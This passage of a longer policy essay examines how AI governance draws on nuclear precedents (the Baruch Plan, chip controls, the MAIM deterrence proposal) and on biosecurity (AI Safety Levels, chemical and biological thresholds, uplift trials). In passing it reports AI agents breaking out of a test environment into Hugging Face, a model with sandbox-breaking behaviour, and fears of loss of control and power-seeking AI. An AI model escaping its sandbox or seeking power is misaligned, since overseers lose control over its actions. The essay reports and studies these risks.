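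In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of "doing good"*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) compared what the movement told the public with what its core members wrote to one another. She concluded that AI and existential risk were priorities for the core from the beginning, while newcomers mostly heard about global poverty. Her stronger suggestion, that the public message served to draw people towards a less popular agenda, is open to dispute, since donors who gave most of their money to global health for a decade presumably cared about it. Her evidence about timing is more useful here. If the core already cared about AI around 2011, it did so eight years before CSET opened and more than a decade before RAND received its gifts, and the people it had learned from were Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

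## Nuclear precedents in arguments for governing AI

Researchers already worried about AI have often turned to nuclear history for advice on what to do about it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or the Cold War. Sophia Hatz researches peace and nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, so she comes to the subject from the nuclear side.

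### Who draws on nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" or "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she kept. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain for insight. She left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that argued that existing treaties should cover particular military uses of AI.

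Because of this selection, the review can't show how common nuclear precedents are in AI governance as a whole. The sample would exclude someone who took lessons only from aviation or medicine, and it favours people who think the nuclear comparison is worth making.

Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address:

- how societies first tried to control a transformative technology, mostly in the 1940s
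- how rival states compete and deter one another
- which international institutions and agreements might manage the risks
- how a country might regulate safety at home, where the model is usually the nuclear power station and not the bomb

She did not classify the authors, but their affiliations show a rough division of labour. Of the five works she lists first in the group on the 1940s, four come from people close to effective altruism or existential-risk studies. Katja Grace wrote hers for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, published Toby Ord's work and another by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute led the fourth, and the fifth is from RAND.

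Security scholars are more prominent in work on military AI and treaties. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center, and Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security. Some people and institutions are hard to assign to either security studies or effective altruism. Matthijs Maas published on arms control in a security journal in 2019 and later reviewed metaphors for AI at the Institute for Law & AI. RAND has received funding from Open Philanthropy.

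### Secrecy before the bomb

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and Szilard then asked physicists in several countries not to publish their measurements of the neutrons it releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939. American journals later agreed to hold back papers on the subject.

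This history interested an institute that was working to reduce risks from future AI. In *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Grace judged that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. According to Hatz, she thought his campaign had probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research could lead.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Ord used the wartime record to argue against a plan for AI in which developers would leave safety work until shortly before they could build a very powerful system. The plan requires a long enough lead over rivals to stop and do that work. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its guards and isolated sites, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak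 at a similar rate even under wartime security, so rivals would stay close behind and the leading team would have very little time for safety work.

Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy could do harm even when it worked, because officials make worse decisions when they can't consult widely, and rivals are less willing to cooperate when they can't see what is happening. The 2013 race model, in which teams are safest when they know least about one another, leaves out secrecy's effect on the quality of decisions.

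The comparison is weakest when it comes to what a thief gains. Someone with a complete bomb design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which took years and large factories to make. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the finished product, though they still need computers to run it. A leak could therefore close the gap between rivals faster than it did in the 1940s. But guarding one file is a narrower task than suppressing an idea that any good physicist might have independently.

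Szilard wanted to keep knowledge from a hostile state, as a security official would, but he began this effort as a private scientist, before governments had a policy on such secrecy. In July 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Effective altruists who study him are learning from someone who helped to start the weapons programme but dissented over how the bomb should be used.

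### International control

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. Two years later an American government committee took up the idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The committee did not believe that inspectors alone could stop a state from turning a civilian programme into a military one.

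Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

Zaidi and Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which influential people seriously discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive. They blame the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They advise against any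 AI agreement that would lock in one country's lead, because rivals won't consider it fair.

Several proposals for governing AI draw on this history. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues revisit the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and suggest an "NPT+", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would allow limited spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use and share its benefits. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is much weaker than Baruch's authority would have been, because states keep their own nuclear plants and the agency inspects how they use them.

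Most of the writers Hatz reviewed doubt that anyone could simply copy the IAEA for AI. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and private companies lead AI development. The destruction of Hiroshima also convinced governments that the danger was real, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

A bargain over AI might be easier to reach than the one Baruch sought in 1946, when he asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while only the United States had the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. If so, the small gap between American and Chinese AI should help. They still consider a broad agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

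### Chips in place of uranium

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on scarce materials. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, and its inspectors can weigh the metal, seal its container and take samples. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, looks for an equivalent in AI. It argues that governments have some hope of controlling advanced chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects and come from a small number of suppliers.

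Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" borrows from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed outside.

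Sastry and colleagues conceded that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. They also saw no close nuclear parallel to releasing a model's weights, which lets people copy and run the model without the hardware that trained it.

A limit on chips may also go out of date. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and design, but developers keep finding ways to train AI with less hardware. Suppose a treaty requires inspections at any site with 100,000 advanced chips, and the number needed for a dangerous system halves every year. After three years, 12,500 chips are enough, but the treaty still doesn't require inspections at sites with fewer than 100,000.

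Even a correct count of AI chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors solved a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet show in advance whether an AI system will do harm, and experts don't agree on how to interpret what happens inside one.

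Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, use nuclear arms control as their main model. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about verification. In a 2023 study of nuclear treaties, he argued that checking compliance for AI might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. Control of inputs draws more on official non-proliferation policy than any other idea in this literature.

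### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* also contains the most direct adaptation of nuclear deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument while answering its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every other country, and even disable their nuclear forces. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to.
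2. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. This could also end in loss of control, so even allies would have reason to fear it.
3. Rivals can find out about such a project, because security at most AI companies is poor.
4. They can also disrupt it. The data centres are large, give off a great deal of heat and are hard to put underground. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to physical strikes.
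5. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance, and more reason to negotiate limits and accept inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this situation. They want to make it more stable through agreed steps of escalation, talks about which activities would provoke an attack, and checks on data centres. They reject both a Manhattan Project for AI and a plan like Baruch's.

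Under mutually assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival succeeds. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold points out that MAIM therefore lacks the retaliatory threat at the centre of the older doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two differ and call the parallel "pedagogical". They find a closer match in American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate, so the Iranian case is a poor guide to whether an attack on either superpower's data centres would stay limited.

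In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney split the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | A reason to accept it | A reason to doubt it | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | Even a superintelligence might not disable every Chinese warhead | 70% |
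| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | China couldn't rely on American promises about its sovereignty | China fears retaliation, or expects to catch up anyway | 60% |
| The United States backs down | Its public would rather avoid nuclear war than gain dominance | It may think China is bluffing, or move its data centres underground | 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The figures are guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent.

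RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme. The state loses the programme if it gives in and also if it is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope that no attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful without stopping a project, because they may push a state towards safer methods or make it divert money from research to protection.

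Another difficulty is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, as David Abecassis suggested, which would leave too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for clear red lines that rivals can monitor, such as a ban on training a model beyond a certain level of skill at hacking. It also says that AI companies would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet open enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage them.

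Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can also deter. They note that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States hasn't said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, because a rival might have held back for other reasons.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that deterrence could make misalignment worse. Each state would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, and training systems to do this might encourage them to seek power. The paper also predicts that any balance based on deterrence would be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

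Some of the firmest criticism of MAIM has come from RAND, where Kahn worked. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr doubts that MAIM's basic threat is credible and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, take inspiration from the Cold War but would make the AI industry better able to withstand attack, whereas MAIM depends on the industry staying vulnerable.

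The MAIM proposal treats data centres like the exposed cities of the Cold War, while Frelinger and Mueller treat them more like the submarines that could survive an attack. Nuclear history offers a precedent for both views, so it can't settle on its own which is right.

### Appeals to the public

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety also published the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster and what to do about it, but they could sign the statement without settling either question. The statement contained no ideas from deterrence theory or arms control.

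Reporters made a more specific comparison in 2026, between the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the one Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt in August 1939. Szilard wrote most of the 1939 letter and wanted Einstein's signature because it would attract attention. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany could be working on them. Both letters warned about a new technology, but Einstein's encouraged the American government to speed up research, which makes it an odd precedent for an appeal about pacing. The comparison came from the press, so it is evidence of how people received the 2026 letter, not of where its signatories got their concern.

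### The critics' case

Gibbons, writing in the defence magazine War on the Rocks in September 2026, examined nuclear analogies for AI involving command and control, safety and the image of the Manhattan Project. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may help others do great harm. Gibbons thinks this analogy is useful as a warning about giving one person so much power. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Company heads answer to investors and face few consequences if they neglect the public interest.

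The American military also aims to keep its nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", a standard it calls surety. Gibbons argues that surety will be much harder to achieve for AI, citing the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face. If advanced models are as dangerous as some experts say, their owners ought to guard them like warheads. That may not be possible for a product with many millions of users, and AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible.

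A separate problem is that some US officials and advisers have embraced the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Einstein later called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which helped prompt the original project, his greatest regret.

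The Manhattan Project was also partly a race against Germany, which had dropped out. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his advisers told him a bomb would take three or four years. The Americans carried on, and tested their first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. A government that uses the Manhattan Project as its model for AI could likewise overestimate how hard its rival is trying.

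Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers and safety organisations invoke the nuclear age while ignoring the safety standards that came out of it. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found technological risk analysis. Starr recommended that nuclear power should expose people to an annual risk of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000, roughly the level they accept in daily life. He thought experts should estimate the danger and democratic institutions should decide how much was acceptable.

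Khlaaf and Myers West say that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks has let AI companies make that decision themselves. They say this talk has also helped companies sell unreliable systems to the military, which could leave American defences easier to attack. Their argument about arms races is persuasive, because a race gives people a reason to accept danger they would otherwise refuse.

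The charge that claims about existential risk weaken safety standards is less convincing. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in a catastrophe from pandemics, nuclear war or AI at about 1 per cent over ten years, or one in 1,000 per year. That is ten times Starr's limit, although his applied to a single technology. Anyone who believed the estimate and accepted his standard would demand stricter controls. Existential-risk claims lead to weaker standards only when someone also argues that the right country or company must develop the technology first.

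Other critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons to be governed by the same methods. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that trained models are software, which companies have a commercial reason to spread. It adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Physics sets the threshold for a nuclear weapon, but a treaty on AI would have to define its own. An essay on the analogy from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, lists the difficulty of observing the threshold first. The first atomic explosion was clearly not ordinary progress, but a state might pass an important point in AI without anyone outside noticing.

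*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because disinformation and other harms spread unpredictably through connected systems. Although CISAC is a security institution, the idea it recommends here came from the dissenters.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Deterrence theory gives researchers precise terms for describing how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry. Failed policies show what to avoid, and researchers learn something even from finding that the IAEA's methods won't work for software. The history of Bohr and Baruch shows that serious people once considered very ambitious plans, which makes it easier to propose such plans for AI.

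This is a good answer to people who reject the analogy because software isn't uranium. It is a weaker answer to Gibbons or Khlaaf and Myers West, who worry about what the comparison encourages governments and companies to do. The precedents make it easier to propose an international authority, but also a crash programme or an attack on data centres.

### Did the precedents come before the worry?

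The oldest study in Hatz's reference list is Grace's, from 2015. Fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute that published it, and in 2002 Bostrom had described a badly programmed superintelligence. Grace, Ord, Zaidi and Dafoe started from the danger of AI and studied the 1940s to learn how people might respond to it. Ord uses the history of Soviet spying as evidence of how fast secrets leak, but his reasons for wanting safety research don't depend on it. The chip proposals likewise assume that some AI systems are dangerous enough to need controls.

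Effective altruists and their allies draw a good deal on nuclear history in their proposals for governing AI, and they usually say so. The work on Szilard and Bohr draws on the tradition of scientists who tried to prevent an arms race, while input controls and MAIM draw on what states did. Baruch's plan belongs partly to each tradition, because officials adopted an idea that scientists had been urging on them and then failed to carry it out.

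MAIM comes closest to changing the worry as well as the response. Bostrom's 2002 passage on superintelligence is about a machine with the wrong goal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry that states will go to war to stop one another from building superintelligence, even if its makers could control it perfectly. This worry comes from reasoning about the balance of power, and a defence planner could take it seriously without believing that AI will ever escape human control.

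## Biosecurity methods in the testing of AI models

Treaty proposals for AI draw mainly on nuclear history, but AI companies took more from biology when they began writing their own safety rules in 2023. A company can test its own model, though it can't inspect a rival's data centre. It can then judge how dangerous the model is and choose precautions to match, much as a laboratory does with a virus.

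### Safety levels from the laboratory

American laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 1, they use organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, and staff need little more than a sink and safe lab practices. At level 4, they study viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms, often in suits with their own air supply. The level depends mainly on how the organism spreads, how badly it harms people and whether doctors can treat the disease.

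This system has both military and civilian origins. Arnold Wedum developed much of the early practice at Fort Detrick, where the US Army researched biological weapons and staff kept catching the diseases they studied. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, civilian biologists, some of whom had called a voluntary pause in certain genetic-engineering experiments, agreed to match containment to estimated risk.

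Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and said it had modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind them as "if-then". If a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company must adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

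AI testing borrows explicitly from biosecurity, but the methods resemble each other less than their names do. A virologist usually knows what an organism does before deciding how to contain it, whereas an AI developer has to find out what a model can do after training it, with tests that may miss something. AI companies also sell access to their models, while laboratories keep their viruses contained.

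The third level, ASL-3, therefore has one standard for security and another for deployment. Anthropic's (2026) running history of the policy reproduces the plans the company published for both in October 2024. For deployment, the company would vet users who needed looser restrictions, filter requests and answers in real time, run slower checks on conversations afterwards, and respond quickly when someone found a way round the filters. For security, it planned measures that came more from intelligence work than from biology, namely clearance levels, a programme against insider threats, sweeps for surveillance devices, and fake model weights as bait for thieves.

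The AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have since become less prominent. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and its notes on ASLs are in an appendix.

Safety rules for AI models, like those in a laboratory, protect people only if staff apply them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's biological filters were off for 11 months of contractor chats. The 133 million figure counts unfiltered chats, not attempts to misuse the model.

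### Dangerous knowledge

Biologists had argued for years about dual-use research. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread between mammals. The board supported publication in 2012, after the scientists revised their papers. Reviewers of such research ask whether the likely benefit justifies the work, and then how much of it to publish.

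The term "information hazard" came from existential-risk studies. Bostrom defined it in 2011 as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Attempts to limit such risks are older than the term. In 1939, Szilard asked physicists to withhold their neutron measurements. In 2019, researchers at Bostrom's Oxford institute, including Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, wrote about information hazards in biotechnology with Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. By then, existential-risk scholars were contributing to biosecurity as well as learning from it.

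AI companies have adopted the same caution. Anthropic's policy has rules on what the company may redact from a published risk report and which outsiders review it. Redaction makes a report harder to check, because readers who can't see how a company tested its model have to take the company's word for the result. Biologists face this trade-off too, but they can often describe a finding without its method, whereas a claim that a model has become dangerous is hard to assess without knowing what the testers asked it.

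### A shared definition of catastrophe

Effective altruists and health-security specialists also developed the term "global catastrophic biological risk" between them, across more than one text. The Johns Hopkins centre proposed a definition in the journal *Health Security* in 2017, the year its first grant from Open Philanthropy began. *For the Good of the Globe* quotes a version that describes such an event as a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments, international bodies and private companies could not control even by working together. The same issue of the journal carried a commentary by Jaime Yassif, then at Open Philanthropy, and a paper by Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Oxford institute on whether reducing existential risk from biology was worth the money.

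The Hopkins definition reflects the concerns of people who plan responses, because it depends on whether anyone could control the event. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), written at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, draws more on the existential-risk tradition. It defines these risks as events that could severely damage civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival. A pandemic that killed 200 million people and overwhelmed every health service would probably meet the Hopkins definition, yet civilisation would almost certainly survive it.

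Neither definition requires intent. *No Place to Hide?* uses the term more broadly, for mass casualties on a continental or global scale, and includes natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. A defence planner who started from capability and intent would have listed only the attacks. By grouping all three, the specialists could argue for vaccines and disease monitoring that help whatever the cause, and effective altruists could compare the total danger with other threats to humanity. AI had no part in the definition and entered the discussion later, as something that might make one of those causes more likely.

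### How thresholds measure uplift

Security scholars had long wondered why so few of the groups that wanted biological weapons managed to make them. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by working beside someone who has it. If she was right, written instructions add less than they seem to. AI reopened the question, because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment.

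Biosecurity specialists ask what a tool adds to the resources people already have, and effective altruists ask the same about a donation. The specific contribution from biosecurity was to distinguish whose ability matters (novices or experts) and for what (known or novel weapons). Both companies' thresholds follow these distinctions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, grouped chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats together, as armed forces do, and graded them from Low to Critical. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical ability and moves nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research areas. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company also stopped separating low from medium risk, which left only the High and Critical levels.

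Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's documents, gives the wording of CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the latest change to CB-2.

| Company | Threshold for known weapons | Threshold for novel weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
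| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can carry out the work without people |

The two lower thresholds are similar in that both concern a person with some training and a weapon that already exists. OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2021, before chatbots were in general use, so the baseline doesn't rise as new models come into ordinary use. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small increases could add up to a large uplift without any single increase crossing the threshold.

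Neither company says how many people a model must help to reach a risk threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 revision, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among 1,000 novices who wanted to do harm, the expected number of successes would be 0.1 on the first reading and 1,000 on the second.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold previously referred to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert members. In May 2026, Anthropic changed it to refer to replacing leading specialists. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification, but in its own policy history the company says it revised the threshold to track the threat better. The change appears to raise the bar, because a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its best members might have met the old threshold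 but would probably not meet the new one.

An earlier threshold, which Anthropic added in March 2025, came closest to a defence ministry's concerns. It covered models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far below extinction. A planner with no interest in humanity's long-term future could accept everything in either company's document.

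### Precaution and proof

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold, though it had not established that it had. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to upgrade its safeguards if it was unsure of a model's level, while it assessed the model further. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

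These decisions are better evidence of how the companies handle doubt than of whether AI can help amateurs make biological weapons, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it can. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has crossed a threshold, which makes the model four times as likely to be below the threshold as above it. The company may still reasonably add filters, because releasing a dangerous model without them could do far more harm than inconveniencing some biologists.

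The finding on a later model was stronger because it was a judgement about the model's ability, not only a refusal to rule something out. *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, had "likely crossed" CB-1, partly because its specific and usable information saved even experts a great deal of time. However, Anthropic was judging its own model, and saving an expert time is different from getting a beginner through the work.

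OpenAI extended its precautionary method from biology to hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was following its 2025 approach to biology when it restricted work on the model Astra in August. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It confirmed the Critical classification in September. The confirmation shows that a precautionary decision can turn out to be right, but it concerned hacking and adds no evidence on biology.

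The biology filters on AI models also restrict legitimate science. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions that November. The widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. In early testing, it blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the protection is no weaker. Organisations can apply for the other version, Mythos 5.2, through a programme that vets life scientists. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also limit access to people they have vetted.

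Anthropic has also reported suspected misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes how the company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That phrase can describe much ordinary research, and because the users were scientists, it is hard to tell what Claude added to their ability without a comparison group.

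### What the experiments found

The first comparisons used written tasks. In a RAND study published in January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had teams plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable experts judged the plans. That month, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions with or without GPT-4. Access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

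A good written answer doesn't show that someone can do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory performance directly. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

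The participants came to a level 2 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that the main measure would be completion of the three central tasks.

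| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, though a difference of one person means very little. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The gap there was just short of statistical significance among all participants but significant among those who attended regularly, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so some of them got further without finishing.

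Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that success at a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with AI as with the internet alone. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74, or about a quarter less likely with AI, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure. The ratio also can't be multiplied across tasks, since the same model estimated a ratio of only 1.3 for the central sequence as a whole.

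A ratio alone doesn't show how large the danger is. If 1,000 people attempt a task, multiplying the success rate by 1.4 produces 20 more successes when 50 would have succeeded unaided, but only 0.4 more when one would have. Estimating the risk requires knowing how many people would try and how hard the rest of the work is, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

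Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about tacit skill, since a video shows how a careful person moves their hands. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The models often made mistakes in work with genetic sequences, and a novice couldn't easily spot them.

The AI group had access from the start to Claude Opus 4, the model that had prompted Anthropic's precaution in May 2025. The result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. Because success was so rare, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. It also used mid-2025 models, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

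The trial itself underwent dual-use review. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing it and gave permission. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio (a biosecurity organisation), each had a representative on the board, though neither controlled the design. By then, biosecurity specialists were working with people worried about autonomous AI, and one of the trial's senior researchers worked at METR, an organisation better known for testing how well AI systems act on their own.

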